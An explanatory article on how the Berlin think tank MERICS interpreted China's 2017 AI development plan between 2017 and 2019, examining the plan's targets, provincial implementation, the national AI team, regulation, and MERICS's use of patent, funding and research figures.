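# How the Berlin institute MERICS read China's 2017 AI plan for Europe, 2017 to 2019

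## The 2017 plan and the institute that analysed it

The State Council, China's central government cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan's main goal is to make China the world's primary centre of innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030, with intermediate goals for 2020 and 2025. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, analysed the plan and the industrial policy around it in 2018 and 2019, and advised European governments and companies on how to respond.

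China had an AI policy before the 2017 plan. Zeng (2020) notes in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that four central bodies had put forward a three-year AI programme in May 2016. The 2017 plan carried more weight because it came from the cabinet and covered the next thirteen years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, treats it as the signature policy of a period of fast, state-backed AI growth that lasted until early 2020. Official economic growth targets were then about 6.5 percent, and China's leaders hoped that state direction in AI would help close the technological gap with the United States.

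### What the plan contains

Four specialists in Chinese technology policy translated the plan into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), available since August 2017. The State Council opened the plan by describing AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine for a slowing economy. It also expected AI to improve public services for an ageing population and help the authorities keep order, partly by detecting changes in the public mood early. It ranked China second in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI and claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition. But it conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

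The State Council set three stages, each with a general aim, two targets for the size of the industry and a goal for regulation.

| Year | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the advanced world level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
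| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, with ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level; China the primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

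One trillion yuan was worth about 130 billion euros in 2018. The core AI industry consists of businesses that make AI, while related industries are the larger group that use it. The State Council did not define the border between the two, so whether China has met a given target is open to dispute. The figures imply that the core industry would grow by 20 to 22 percent a year between 2020 and 2030. Related industries would grow fivefold between 2020 and 2025, then double by 2030. The core would still be only a tenth the size of related industries in 2030, so the planners expected most of the economic gain to come from using AI in factories, hospitals, farms and cities.

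The tasks that follow cover research, the economy, public services, cooperation between civilian and military institutions, infrastructure and a set of large national science projects. The plan has no overall budget. Instead, the State Council listed possible sources of money, from public funds to angel investors and the financial markets. It also gave the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to push the work forward. One of the plan's four basic principles is "market-dominant", which means that companies choose the technical route and lead on product standards, while government plans, supports and regulates.

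In the plan, the State Council promised Chinese AI companies help with mergers, acquisitions and research centres abroad, and encouraged foreign companies to open research centres in China. It also wanted Chinese firms to help write international technical standards or lead that work. The plan names neither Europe nor the United States, so readers had to infer what it meant for European industry.

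The plan goes into a good deal of detail on the goals in the last column of the table, though commentators quote them far less often than the industry figures. The State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system to trace faults and assign responsibility. It wanted safety rules first for self-driving vehicles and service robots, where practical use was furthest along, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. Regulators were to supervise the design and use of AI systems, with standard test methods, a shared testing platform and security certification. They would concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the 2025 goal of security assessment can cover accidents as well as threats to the state.

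The drafters wanted early safety rules so that companies could bring new technology into use quickly, and the chapter's heading refers to laws and norms that "promote the development of AI". In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the translators Creemers, Triolo and colleagues still called the attention to law and ethics unusually foresighted, and added that the results would reflect China's own model of government.

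The same analysts were more doubtful about the plan itself. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, compared it to a list for Santa Claus, with many wishes and few ways to fulfil them other than money. Unlike a moon landing, which has one clear objective, the plan had dozens, some of them included only to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers still expected the government to spend considerable resources on it. He thought it was a mistake to read the plan merely as a bid for world domination, since its drafters were mainly concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of health care. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan served the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. They expected private companies to lead the development of AI because they had the data and paid higher salaries. On this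 reading, Europeans who take the targets as a timetable for world domination misjudge both the purpose of the targets and the government's control over the result.

### How it differs from Made in China 2025

MERICS came to the AI plan from its work on an older policy, Made in China 2025, which the State Council had issued in May 2015 to modernise ten manufacturing and technology industries, among them robotics, aviation, medical devices and next-generation information technology. Planners placed AI under next-generation information technology and gave it more prominence only when they revised the policy's technical roadmap in 2017. Looking back after ten years, MERICS described the policy's original purpose as avoiding the "middle-income trap", in which growth stalls before a country becomes wealthy.

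The two plans also set different kinds of targets. Made in China 2025 set targets for market share. Chinese suppliers were to provide 70 percent of basic core components and important basic materials on the domestic market by 2025. Semi-official documents added figures for particular products, such as 70 percent for industrial robots and 40 percent for mobile phone chips. If China meets such a target, foreign suppliers necessarily have a smaller share of the Chinese market. The industry targets in the 2017 AI plan are for size, and a large Chinese AI industry does not in itself require a smaller European one. Anyone arguing that the AI plan would hurt Europe therefore had to explain how, whether through competition in other markets, technical standards or the purchase of European firms.

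In *China's Digital Rise*, a MERICS paper, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg (2019) saw the main difference between Made in China 2025 and the 2017 plan as one of tone. They contrasted the gradual targets of Made in China 2025, and its emphasis on open-source software and cross-border work, with the 2017 plan's open ambition for global leadership. The contrast is real but overstated, because the 2017 plan also includes open-source development among its four principles and encourages cooperation with foreign research institutes. They also wrote that Made in China 2025 called for an AI industry worth more than 150 billion dollars, but that figure looks like the 2017 plan's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan, which was worth roughly the same. In *MERICS Economic Indicators*, a quarterly survey, Zenglein and Kärnfelt (2018) likewise compared local AI targets with the national targets "set in the Made in China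 2025 agenda".

The two policies were mixed together because they overlap. The AI plan's section on smart manufacturing refers to China's aim of becoming a strong manufacturing country, which was the slogan of the 2015 policy. The industry ministry also wrote the three-year action plan of December 2017 for the AI plan's first stage. MERICS saw the two policies as parts of one campaign, and many of its researchers' beliefs about AI policy began as conclusions about machine tools and robots.

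### MERICS and its 2016 study

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, founded MERICS in 2013 and was its main funder when the AI texts appeared. The institute's founding director, the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, was known for research on how Beijing turns local experiments into national policy. Zeng later used that research to dispute the view that Chinese AI is a top-down project.

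MERICS wrote for officials in Brussels and the national capitals, business associations, company managers and journalists, who had to make decisions about China but mostly could not read Chinese. It also sought press attention. On 2 July 2019, it published its second large study of Made in China 2025, with a press release that called Germany "too eager a supporter" of China's industrial strategy. The German broadcaster DW carried a report the same day, Graupner's *China's bumpy road to tech leadership* (2019).

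The first large study, *Made in China 2025* (Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues, 2016), had appeared in December 2016. It drew on Chinese policy documents, expert journals and newspapers, interviews with more than 60 people from companies, associations and politics in China and Europe, and original counts of patents and subsidies. It rated countries as most exposed if manufacturing made up a large share of their economy and high-tech industries a large share of their manufacturing. The later work on AI used the same method, starting from a Chinese document and looking for its effects on European industry.

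MERICS's central finding was that China aimed to gradually replace foreign technology with Chinese technology at home and then help its companies enter markets abroad. In the short term foreign suppliers would profit, because Chinese factories needed their machines. By the institute's figures, China had 19 industrial robots for every 10,000 industrial workers in 2015, against 301 in Germany and 531 in South Korea. MERICS expected these sales opportunities to shrink sharply within a decade. It also compared state funding. One Chinese state fund for computer chips had received 139 billion yuan, or 19 billion euros, while the German federal government had so far provided 200 million euros for research on Industry 4.0, the German programme for networked factories that had inspired the Chinese policy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets an investment fund for one industry against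 research grants for another.

Wübbeke and colleagues expected a small group of leading Chinese companies to become fierce international competitors. They expected the broad modernisation of Chinese industry to fail, because local governments overspent in campaigns, officials fixed on numerical targets, and many enterprises did not want to buy expensive equipment while labour was still cheap. They thought a few strong companies in the right industries would be enough to endanger Europe. This made their warning harder to refute, since evidence of waste in China no longer counted against it. They recommended, among other things, closer screening of state-led takeovers and a narrow European industrial policy for cyber defence.

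On 22 March 2021 the Chinese government sanctioned MERICS, along with three other organisations and ten individuals, in retaliation for European Union sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The dispute was about human rights rather than technology policy, and it came almost two years after the last of the main texts on the AI plan.

### The main texts

The analysis is spread over several publications of very different lengths, and a small group wrote most of it. Jaqueline Ives and Max Zenglein had both worked on the 2016 study, and Anna Holzmann contributed to three of the texts below.

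- In spring 2018 Ives and Holzmann wrote about the part of local governments in AI policy. Zeng quotes their description of a "top-down approach" that mobilises capital and labour for a specific target, even at the risk of waste.
- In April 2018 Zenglein and Kärnfelt tracked provincial and municipal AI plans as part of their survey of the Chinese economy.
- In mid-2018 Rebecca Arcesati, Caroline Meinhardt, Michael Laha and Václav Kopecký compared the European Commission's new AI strategy with the Chinese one. MERICS's *Europe's AI strategy is no match for China's drive for global dominance* is a short comment that grew out of a training programme at the institute. Two of its four authors worked elsewhere, and all four took sole responsibility for the content.
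- In April 2019 Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg examined China's digital policy as a whole, with case studies of AI, 5G mobile networks, blockchain and quantum computing. Their paper began as a commission from the European Commission's in-house think tank.
- In July 2019 Zenglein and Holzmann (2019), in *Evolving Made in China 2025*, returned to the industrial policy after four years. Chinese officials had largely stopped using its name in response to foreign criticism. Zenglein and Holzmann set out to show that the policy itself continued, and what it was already doing to European companies and research.

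These texts share one thesis. The Chinese state can direct enough money, officials and companies towards AI to make China a leading competitor, although it wastes resources and still depends on foreign technology, above all chips. Europe has strong research but lacks comparable ambition and a common policy. Unless its governments act together, it will lose influence over the rules for AI and lose markets to Chinese companies.

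## How MERICS thought the plan was carried out

The 2017 plan had dozens of goals and no overall budget, so its effect depended on what ministries, local governments and companies did with it. MERICS researchers wrote in 2018 and 2019 that a ministry turned the goals into a list of products, provinces and cities wrote their own plans, the state backed chosen companies, and regulators gave those companies room to grow. Critics accept most of these observations but dispute who was leading whom.

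### The three-year action plan

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan for the first stage, 2018 to 2020. The State Council had set general aims for that stage, and the action plan added numerical targets for particular products and components. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) has the full text in English.

| Task | What it covers | Some targets for 2020 |
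|---|---|---|
| Smart products | Connected vehicles, service robots, drones, medical imaging, video recognition, voice systems, translation, smart home products | Chinese speech recognition 96 percent accurate on average; translation between Chinese and English over 85 percent accurate |
| Core foundations | Sensors, neural network chips, open-source platforms | Data-centre chips capable of 128 trillion calculations per second |
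| Smart manufacturing | Machine tools, industrial robots, 3D printing, control, inspection and logistics equipment, new ways of running factories | Operating costs and product development time in digital workshops both down 20 percent |
| Support systems | Training data, standards and patents, networks, cybersecurity | Networks fit for the AI industry in over 90 percent of the country |

In July 2019, Zenglein and Holzmann printed much the same list as a chart of China's "next-generation AI industry", crediting the ministry but not naming the action plan. The chart is a reliable guide to the plan's scope because it includes all eight product groups, the three foundations and the four support systems, though it omits machine tools, 3D printing and the new ways of running factories. A few entries, such as customer-service robots, are not in the action plan, so MERICS probably used other ministry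 material as well. Under neural network chips, the chart singles out those built into end devices, while the ministry also set a target for the more powerful chips that train AI models in data centres.

The chart includes none of the ministry's figures, so it shows how many fields the ministry wanted to develop but not how far it expected each to advance in three years.

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, noted in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the ministry convened 30 leading companies to develop the indicators. He took this as a sign of the government's strong guiding role. It also means that companies helped set the targets the government then wanted them to meet.

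The action plan includes no funding figure. The ministry pointed to existing funds, including one for Made in China 2025, encouraged local governments to invest more, and promised to foster a group of leading AI companies. Zenglein and Holzmann also mention a later ministry programme that simplified funding applications. Its Chinese title includes *jiebang*, an old expression for taking down an official notice to volunteer for a job. Companies were likewise meant to volunteer for tasks the ministry had advertised.

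### Provincial and city plans

A national technology plan in China would achieve little if local governments ignored it, because much of the money for technology policy comes from their budgets. In a 2020 essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Ding put the local share of public spending on science and technology at 59 percent in 2015–2016, up from 48 percent in 2007–2011.

Zenglein and Kärnfelt found that 18 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had AI plans by mid-April 2018, nine months after the State Council issued the national plan. They saw this quick response as part of a wider centralisation of power under the Communist Party. They also found that the local targets added up to far more than the national ones.

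MERICS named Made in China 2025 as the source of the national targets, but its comparison with provincial targets makes sense only with the 2017 plan's targets for 2020, above all the 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry. Later counts also found that the provinces' combined targets exceeded that figure. Zeng added up the core-industry targets of 11 provinces and reached 344 billion yuan. Shanghai's 100 billion and Sichuan's 50 billion would together have met the national target. For related industries, ten provinces promised a total of 2 trillion yuan, twice the national target.

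Ding's total for the core industry was higher, at 429 billion yuan. Part of the difference probably comes from Sichuan, whose target is the same as Beijing's in Zeng's figures but twice Beijing's in Nesta's essay. Ding thought the higher target was infeasible, since Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies as Sichuan. None of these totals measures a real industry, because the limits of the core industry were left undefined, but they do show that local officials promised much more than the central government had asked for.

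MERICS explained this behaviour with an example from Made in China 2025. The national policy aimed for 70 patents per 10 billion yuan of core business income by 2020. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, aimed for 80, its city of Ningbo for 105, and Yuyao, a smaller city under Ningbo, for 110. The province favoured 11 industries, Ningbo six and Yuyao four. Zenglein and Holzmann thought that local governments used such plans to steer their own economies while showing devotion to Beijing, and that competition for central funds and prestige largely drove these governments. "All too often", they added, officials simply rebranded projects they already had.

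The central government tried to reduce the duplication by giving each province its own specialities from a list of 115 industrial sub-fields. The scheme gave almost half the provinces a focus on chips. Zenglein and Holzmann left open whether the scheme would prevent overcapacity.

### The national team and the levers over companies

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies as the first members of an AI "national team". Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, reported the field given to each:

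- Baidu, the search company, would work on self-driving vehicles.
- Alibaba's cloud division would develop "city brains", AI systems for traffic and other urban services.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, would develop computer vision for medical diagnosis.
- iFlytek, which already dominated voice recognition in China, would continue with voice.

Each company was to build an "open innovation platform" in its field, a base of technology that other companies and researchers could use. The ministry was choosing among businesses that had grown without its help. Triolo and Goodrich point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that the technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The two writers expected the state's effort to reach far beyond those few companies.

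Zenglein and Holzmann instead credited the industry ministry with recruiting the team. They left out Tencent and included SenseTime, a facial recognition company that joined in 2018. Crediting the wrong ministry matters because the two ministries were rivals. Zeng, drawing on Ding, counts four central agencies that fought for control of AI policy. Readers of the MERICS account would not learn that the national team belonged to one side in that contest.

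Team membership was one of many ways to influence a company. In April 2019, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg sorted these into four groups in a table of how "the party state guides the market".

The first group of levers is party work. The Communist Party sets up committees inside companies, gives entrepreneurs seats in political institutions and pushes for projects it considers crucial. The second is government support, which includes places on the national team, tax deductions, privileged access to public procurement, and user data that companies can use to improve their algorithms. The third is finance. Favoured companies get easier access to bank loans and capital markets, and state-backed venture funds invest in them. The state may also buy "special management shares", a stake of 1 or 2 percent in a listed company. The last is regulation, which includes late or lax enforcement and special exemptions.

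Most of these levers are benefits, but they still give the state control, because a company that depends on procurement contracts or exemptions has reason to fear losing them. Zenglein and Holzmann wrote that once a private company leads a strategically important sector, the government expects it to align its research and investment with national policy. They warned that party cells and political demands could turn private companies into something close to state-owned ones, and that decisions made for political reasons could make them less successful.

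MERICS also thought that the heads of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent had some say over party policy in their fields, and that private technology companies had largely driven the government's stronger emphasis on AI. On this account, some of the companies the plan supported had helped to bring it about.

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, is an example of how the steps worked together. After the 2017 plan, the provincial and city governments issued guidelines for China Speech Valley, a cluster of speech technology companies, and aimed to spend 3.2 billion yuan on the field by 2020. iFlytek, the national team's voice specialist, is based there. By January 2019 the cluster had more than 300 companies, according to Nesta. MERICS (2018) had mentioned the cluster the previous spring under the heading "Local governments power up national agenda".

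### Light regulation and the rules that followed

Zenglein and Holzmann wrote that the state took a "comparatively light regulatory touch" with emerging technologies, which left companies free to try business models and compete. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg quoted an unofficial slogan, "First develop, then regulate", and counted cautious regulation among China's structural advantages. Nesta presented the same approach in 2020 as a lesson for Britain.

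This was a fair description of AI policy at the time. The Carnegie Endowment likewise describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of minimal regulation. But the government was lenient mainly towards new commercial products. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg themselves described the Cyber Security Law of 2017, which required companies to store personal and other important data in China, and rules that made chat group providers liable for what users wrote. An e-commerce law followed in January 2019. Officials who helped draft it worried about the power of companies such as Alibaba, which had its own customs arrangements and security guards. In 2018, Ding doubted that lax privacy rules would keep helping Chinese AI companies, because a new data protection law was coming into effect.

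Binding rules for AI came soon afterwards. In December 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must register algorithms that can influence public opinion. Rules on synthetic images, sound and text took effect in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI followed in August. Companies that offer the public generative AI services able to shape opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies in Beijing had completed filings for 259 large models by 23 July 2026, according to B360 Nepal's *China Focus*, and authorities in Shanghai had approved 169 by the end of June.

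China's government loosened AI restrictions between 2022 and early 2025 to boost growth, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). For example, in the April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures, regulators wanted companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. In the final version, they asked companies to take effective steps to improve the data, and exempted systems not offered to the public.

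The slogan that MERICS quoted has therefore held up well, including its second half, but the institute's view of China as weakly regulated has not. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg expected China's "weak regulatory environment" to affect digital ethics around the world. Three years later, Chinese companies were subject to some of the world's first binding rules on algorithms.

### Was it top-down?

In a 2020 article, Zeng directly attacks Ives and Holzmann's 2018 description of Chinese AI policy as "top-down". Zeng argues that the State Council took existing local initiatives and raised them to the national level. The main evidence is the timing of the provincial plans. Ten provinces issued 11 AI plans in 2015 and seven issued nine in 2016, so 14 different provinces had 20 plans before the national one. The earliest provincial plan dates from 2009. All 14 provinces issued further plans after July 2017,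 and Zeng regards many of these as old plans relabelled to attract central money.

Ding had made a related argument in March 2018 in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which lists as myths the beliefs that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council's plan and that the Chinese approach is "top-down and monolithic". Ding thought the central government had an important guiding role, but that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursued their own interests. Ding listed Hefei, which looks like a model of central command, among the cities that had AI policies before the national plan.

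The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because local governments may have written some of the 20 plans in response to earlier central policies. Zeng's example of an early local plan is Guangdong's plan for "intelligent manufacturing", announced in February 2016. The State Council had made smart manufacturing a national priority nine months earlier, in Made in China 2025. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh point out in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government had also named AI as a growth sector in its Internet Plus plan of 2015. These policies cannot explain the local plans from 2009 to 2012, but whether those were AI plans at all depends on a definition that Zeng admits is vague.

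Ives and Holzmann had also claimed less than Zeng's article suggests. They had allowed for waste, so Zeng's evidence of duplicated projects and inflated targets is what one would expect if they were right. By July 2019, MERICS had itself reported the rebranding of local projects and credited private companies with most new business models in AI, so the two sides had come to agree on most of the facts.

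MERICS and Zeng interpret the competition between provinces differently. MERICS sees it as Beijing's way of getting things done, in which the central government announces a priority and local officials compete to serve it. Zeng thinks local officials use a vague slogan to fund what they already wanted, and that Beijing has little power to steer them. Which reading is right depends on whether local governments adopt the central government's goals or only its vocabulary.

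Khanal and colleagues compared the 2017 plan with the provincial policies that cite it. They searched the documents for references to Xi Jinping, defence, national security, international competition and cooperation between civilian and military institutions. Provincial governments committed substantial money to AI, but gave priority to their local economies and did not share the central government's security ambitions. Politically and economically powerful provinces tended to respond faster and to adapt the policy more to local needs. Between 2017 and May 2023, local governments issued more than 500 policies with AI in the title. Beijing could evidently get nearly everyone to work on AI, which supports MERICS's reading, but most did so for their own reasons, as Zeng had argued.

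More recent research is similarly divided. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, reject the top-down picture and describe central and local governments that collaborate with companies. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, calls Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested". But Bartley thinks the older picture of fragmented authority is becoming less accurate, because the party now treats AI as a matter of national security and presses local governments and companies to comply. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, also stresses central direction. Yet its own chronology shows that the city of Beijing and several provinces had initiatives for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, from 2020, while the State Council adopted related targets only in August 2025. Zeng described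 the same order of events for the 2017 plan, with local governments acting before the central government.

MERICS has moved away from a single label. In a report on Chinese self-reliance in AI, MERICS (2025) distinguishes between chips, the software frameworks used to build models, and applications, and finds that Beijing treats each differently. This fits the evidence better than "top-down" or "bottom-up", because a state needs more control to build a chip industry almost from nothing than to get more people to use chatbots.

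All 31 provincial five-year plans published in June 2026 name AI as a priority, which shows the reach of central policy. They also show its limits. Beijing has long wanted the provinces to specialise, but 28 of them name semiconductors and 27 name robotics. According to Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026), their lists of favoured industries overlap more than at any time in decades. Chinese critics quoted by Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, complain of uncoordinated projects and wasted resources. Some local governments have responded by creating AI bureaus. The Haizhu district of Guangzhou opened one in December 2025 to address what the state news agency Xinhua (2025) called "fragmented management".

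## How MERICS measured China's strength in AI

In their 2019 case study of AI for MERICS, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg listed China's achievements under the heading "Quantitative leadership" and its problems under "Dependency on foreign suppliers". They thought China led most rankings of patents, research spending and funding, but still bought its chips abroad and had too few skilled people. MERICS took its figures for China's lead from other organisations, and some of those figures support the claim less well than MERICS assumed.

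### Patents, papers, investment and researchers

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote that China filed 30,000 AI patents in 2018, 2.5 times as many as the United States. They took the figure from a Japanese press report, Nikkei's *China overtakes US in AI patent rankings* (2019). Chinese companies sent about 95 percent of their filings to China's patent office. A patent gives rights only in the territory of the office that grants it, so most of these filings did not protect Chinese inventions in Europe. More than half of China's filings were for image processing, the technology behind facial recognition. IBM, Microsoft and Google each filed more AI patents between 2016 and 2018 than any Chinese company.

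A count of filings also doesn't measure their quality. Critics have repeatedly questioned the quality of Chinese patents, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw signs of improvement. More recent evidence favours China. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* (2026) summarises a study by four economists, who counted 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States. In both countries, a company's share price tended to rise more when it received an AI patent than when it received another kind of patent. But Chinese inventors cited American patents far more than Americans cited Chinese ones. The patent figures were good evidence that Chinese AI was growing fast, but weaker evidence that it had overtaken American AI.

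MERICS printed a chart of the number of research papers each region published annually from 2003 to 2017, using data from the AI Index, a statistical project at Stanford. China was catching up quickly with Europe, which still published more than either China or the United States. The chart did not account for the papers' quality, but a measure of quality would have helped China's case. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, a later MERICS report (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), cites data showing that China's share of highly cited AI papers had passed the American share by 2016 and reached roughly 40 percent in 2021. A considerable proportion of these papers came from joint work with Americans.

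In its mid-2018 comment on Europe's AI strategy, MERICS wrote that nearly half of all global investment in AI start-ups in 2017 went to China. This matches an estimate by CB Insights, an American data company, which put China's share at 48 percent and the United States' share at 38 percent. Other estimates differ widely. DEVELOPMENT Solutions' *China's '1+N' funding strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study that the European Commission paid for, cites a calculation by Tsinghua University that China received 70 percent of the world's AI investment in 2017. It adds that foreign sources put the United States first.

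Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg write that China had about 39,000 AI researchers, less than half the American number. The figure comes from Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. A headcount depends on who qualifies as a researcher, and a leading scientist counts the same as a recent graduate.

MERICS warned that "quantitative assessments have limitations", citing the debate over whether the volume of China's data, often named as the country's main advantage, was becoming less useful. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg did not apply the warning to patents or funding, where it was needed just as much.

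### Ding's index of AI potential

Ding had used two of the same figures in 2018 and reached a less impressive result for China. His AI Potential Index has four drivers, each made up of one or more measures of a country's share of the world total.

| Driver | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing for makers of reprogrammable chips, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
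| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial sector | Funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| **Index** | **Average of the four drivers** | **17** | **33** |

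China scored about half as much as the United States and led only in data. MERICS had quoted China's 48 percent share of start-up funding in 2017, but that year was exceptional. The table also shows that China received only 6.6 percent of investment in AI companies over the previous five years.

The index has weaknesses too. Ding gave all four drivers equal weight, although nobody knows whether data matter as much as chips. The index also counts phone users, which measures the volume of data, and MERICS had good reason to doubt volume as a measure. Even so, all eight measures together would have given a reader a more modest view of China's position than the start-up figure alone.

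### Tianjin's fund and France's budget

The most striking comparison in the MERICS texts is between France, which had set up a fund of 1.5 billion euros for AI research and development, and the single Chinese city of Tianjin, which had 13.5 billion euros. The two sums are different kinds of money. The press had already drawn similar contrasts. The headline of *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a news report reposted by the data-centre company Chayora, describes the fund as "dwarfing" the European Union's spending plans.

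| | Tianjin | France |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | The city government, May 2018 | President Emmanuel Macron, March 2018 |
| Amount | 100 billion yuan, about 13 billion euros | 1.5 billion euros |
| Kind of money | Investment funds, still to be raised from financial institutions, private companies and other investors | Public spending |
| Period | None reported | Up to 2022 |
| Purpose | Companies in fields such as robots, hardware and software | Research and innovation |

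MERICS described the Tianjin money less accurately over time. In mid-2018 it correctly described a planned fund combining public and private investment. By April 2019, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote in one passage that the city would "pump" the money into AI research, and in another that China had pledged it to Tianjin. They cited Reuters' *China's city of Tianjin to set up $16-billion artificial intelligence fund* (2018), which reported only that the city planned to set up funds for the AI industry. In China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds*, the vice-mayor Sun Wenkui likewise spoke of expanding the city's technology industry. Chayora's report describes only a separate smart manufacturing fund as coming from the city budget. That fund is 10 billion yuan, or about 1.3 billion euros, slightly less than the French sum.

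China Money Network's *Tianjin Sets Up $15.7B Fund-Of-Funds To Boost AI And Smart Industry* (2018) calls the larger scheme a fund of funds, which would put money into smaller funds that then look for further investors. The government's share in such schemes is usually small. By August 2018, the central government had contributed 62.5 billion yuan to its largest guidance fund, whose total size was 290 billion, according to DEVELOPMENT Solutions. Similarly, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that three city-backed funds plan to put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 smaller funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion.

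In both cases the sponsor's share is about a fifth. Tianjin did not announce its share of the 100 billion yuan, but as an illustration, a fifth would be some 2.6 billion euros. That is less than twice the French sum, while the full 100 billion yuan is almost nine times the French sum. A guidance fund also buys stakes in companies to sell at a profit, while a government that pays for research does not expect its money back.

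Comparing central research grants would have been fairer. DEVELOPMENT Solutions found that China's new national AI project offered 870 million yuan in its first call, in October 2018. The national science foundation's department for AI and automation awarded nearly 700 million yuan that year. Together these come to about 200 million euros. France's 1.5 billion euros, spread evenly over five years, is 300 million a year. The Chinese total leaves out other national programmes that paid for AI research, but it suggests that the two countries' research grants were much closer in size than MERICS's readers would have thought.

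Three months later, in July 2019, Zenglein and Holzmann of MERICS reported that China had more than 1,800 government industrial investment funds with a combined size of about 3 trillion yuan. They also gave the best argument against the comparison, warning that to show loyalty to central policy, local authorities overstate how much they have collected, and that pledges are "often much higher than those eventually deployed".

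Tianjin had made large announcements before. In April 2017, Caixin Global's *Tianjin Jumps On Industry-Fund Bandwagon* (2017) reported that the city hoped to raise up to 500 billion yuan from banks and the private sector for another guidance fund. Tianjin Municipal Government's draft plan for 2025 to 2027, *天津市促进人工智能创新发展三年行动方案*, aims for the city's core AI companies to reach a combined revenue of 100 billion yuan by 2027, the same amount that the fund announced in 2018 was supposed to hold.

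In the Tianjin passage of the April 2019 case study, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also attributed the 150-billion-dollar industry target to Made in China 2025, which, as DEVELOPMENT Solutions notes, does not explicitly mention AI. MERICS had correctly attributed the target to the 2017 plan in its comment the year before. Because of the mistake, readers would assume that China wanted to reach this size by 2025, when the State Council had set the target for 2030.

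### Chips, talent and the "AI bubble"

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also listed China's dependence on foreign chips and "a critical lack of skilled talent" as weaknesses. They reported a warning from Chinese experts that the government was creating an "AI bubble" by investing too much and spreading the money badly. On this view, the large sums that MERICS counted as a strength could also do harm, because they kept weak companies alive and paid for capacity that nobody needed.

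Zenglein and Holzmann drew the dependence as a diagram with three layers, which they called a "House of Cards":

- Future technologies are at the top, where China is strongest. The examples are autonomous driving, smart cities and facial recognition.
- Core technologies are in the middle. They include AI itself, industrial robots and batteries for electric vehicles.
- Foundational technologies are at the bottom, where China is weakest. These are semiconductors, new materials and basic research.

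The diagram shows how China could be a leader in facial recognition and still be vulnerable. A company can build an excellent product from foreign chips and published research, but it can't keep making the product if the supply of chips stops. Zenglein and Holzmann supported the point with trade data. Excluding computers and telecommunications equipment, China had a trade deficit in high-tech goods because it still imported the most advanced components and machinery.

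The diagram has no scale, and each layer groups technologies in which China's position varies widely. Batteries are in the middle layer, although Zenglein and Holzmann report that Chinese companies in the world's top ten held 53 percent of the global market for electric vehicle batteries in 2017. Semiconductors and basic research share the bottom layer, but a foreign government can block a shipment of chips far more easily than it can stop Chinese scientists from reading published papers.

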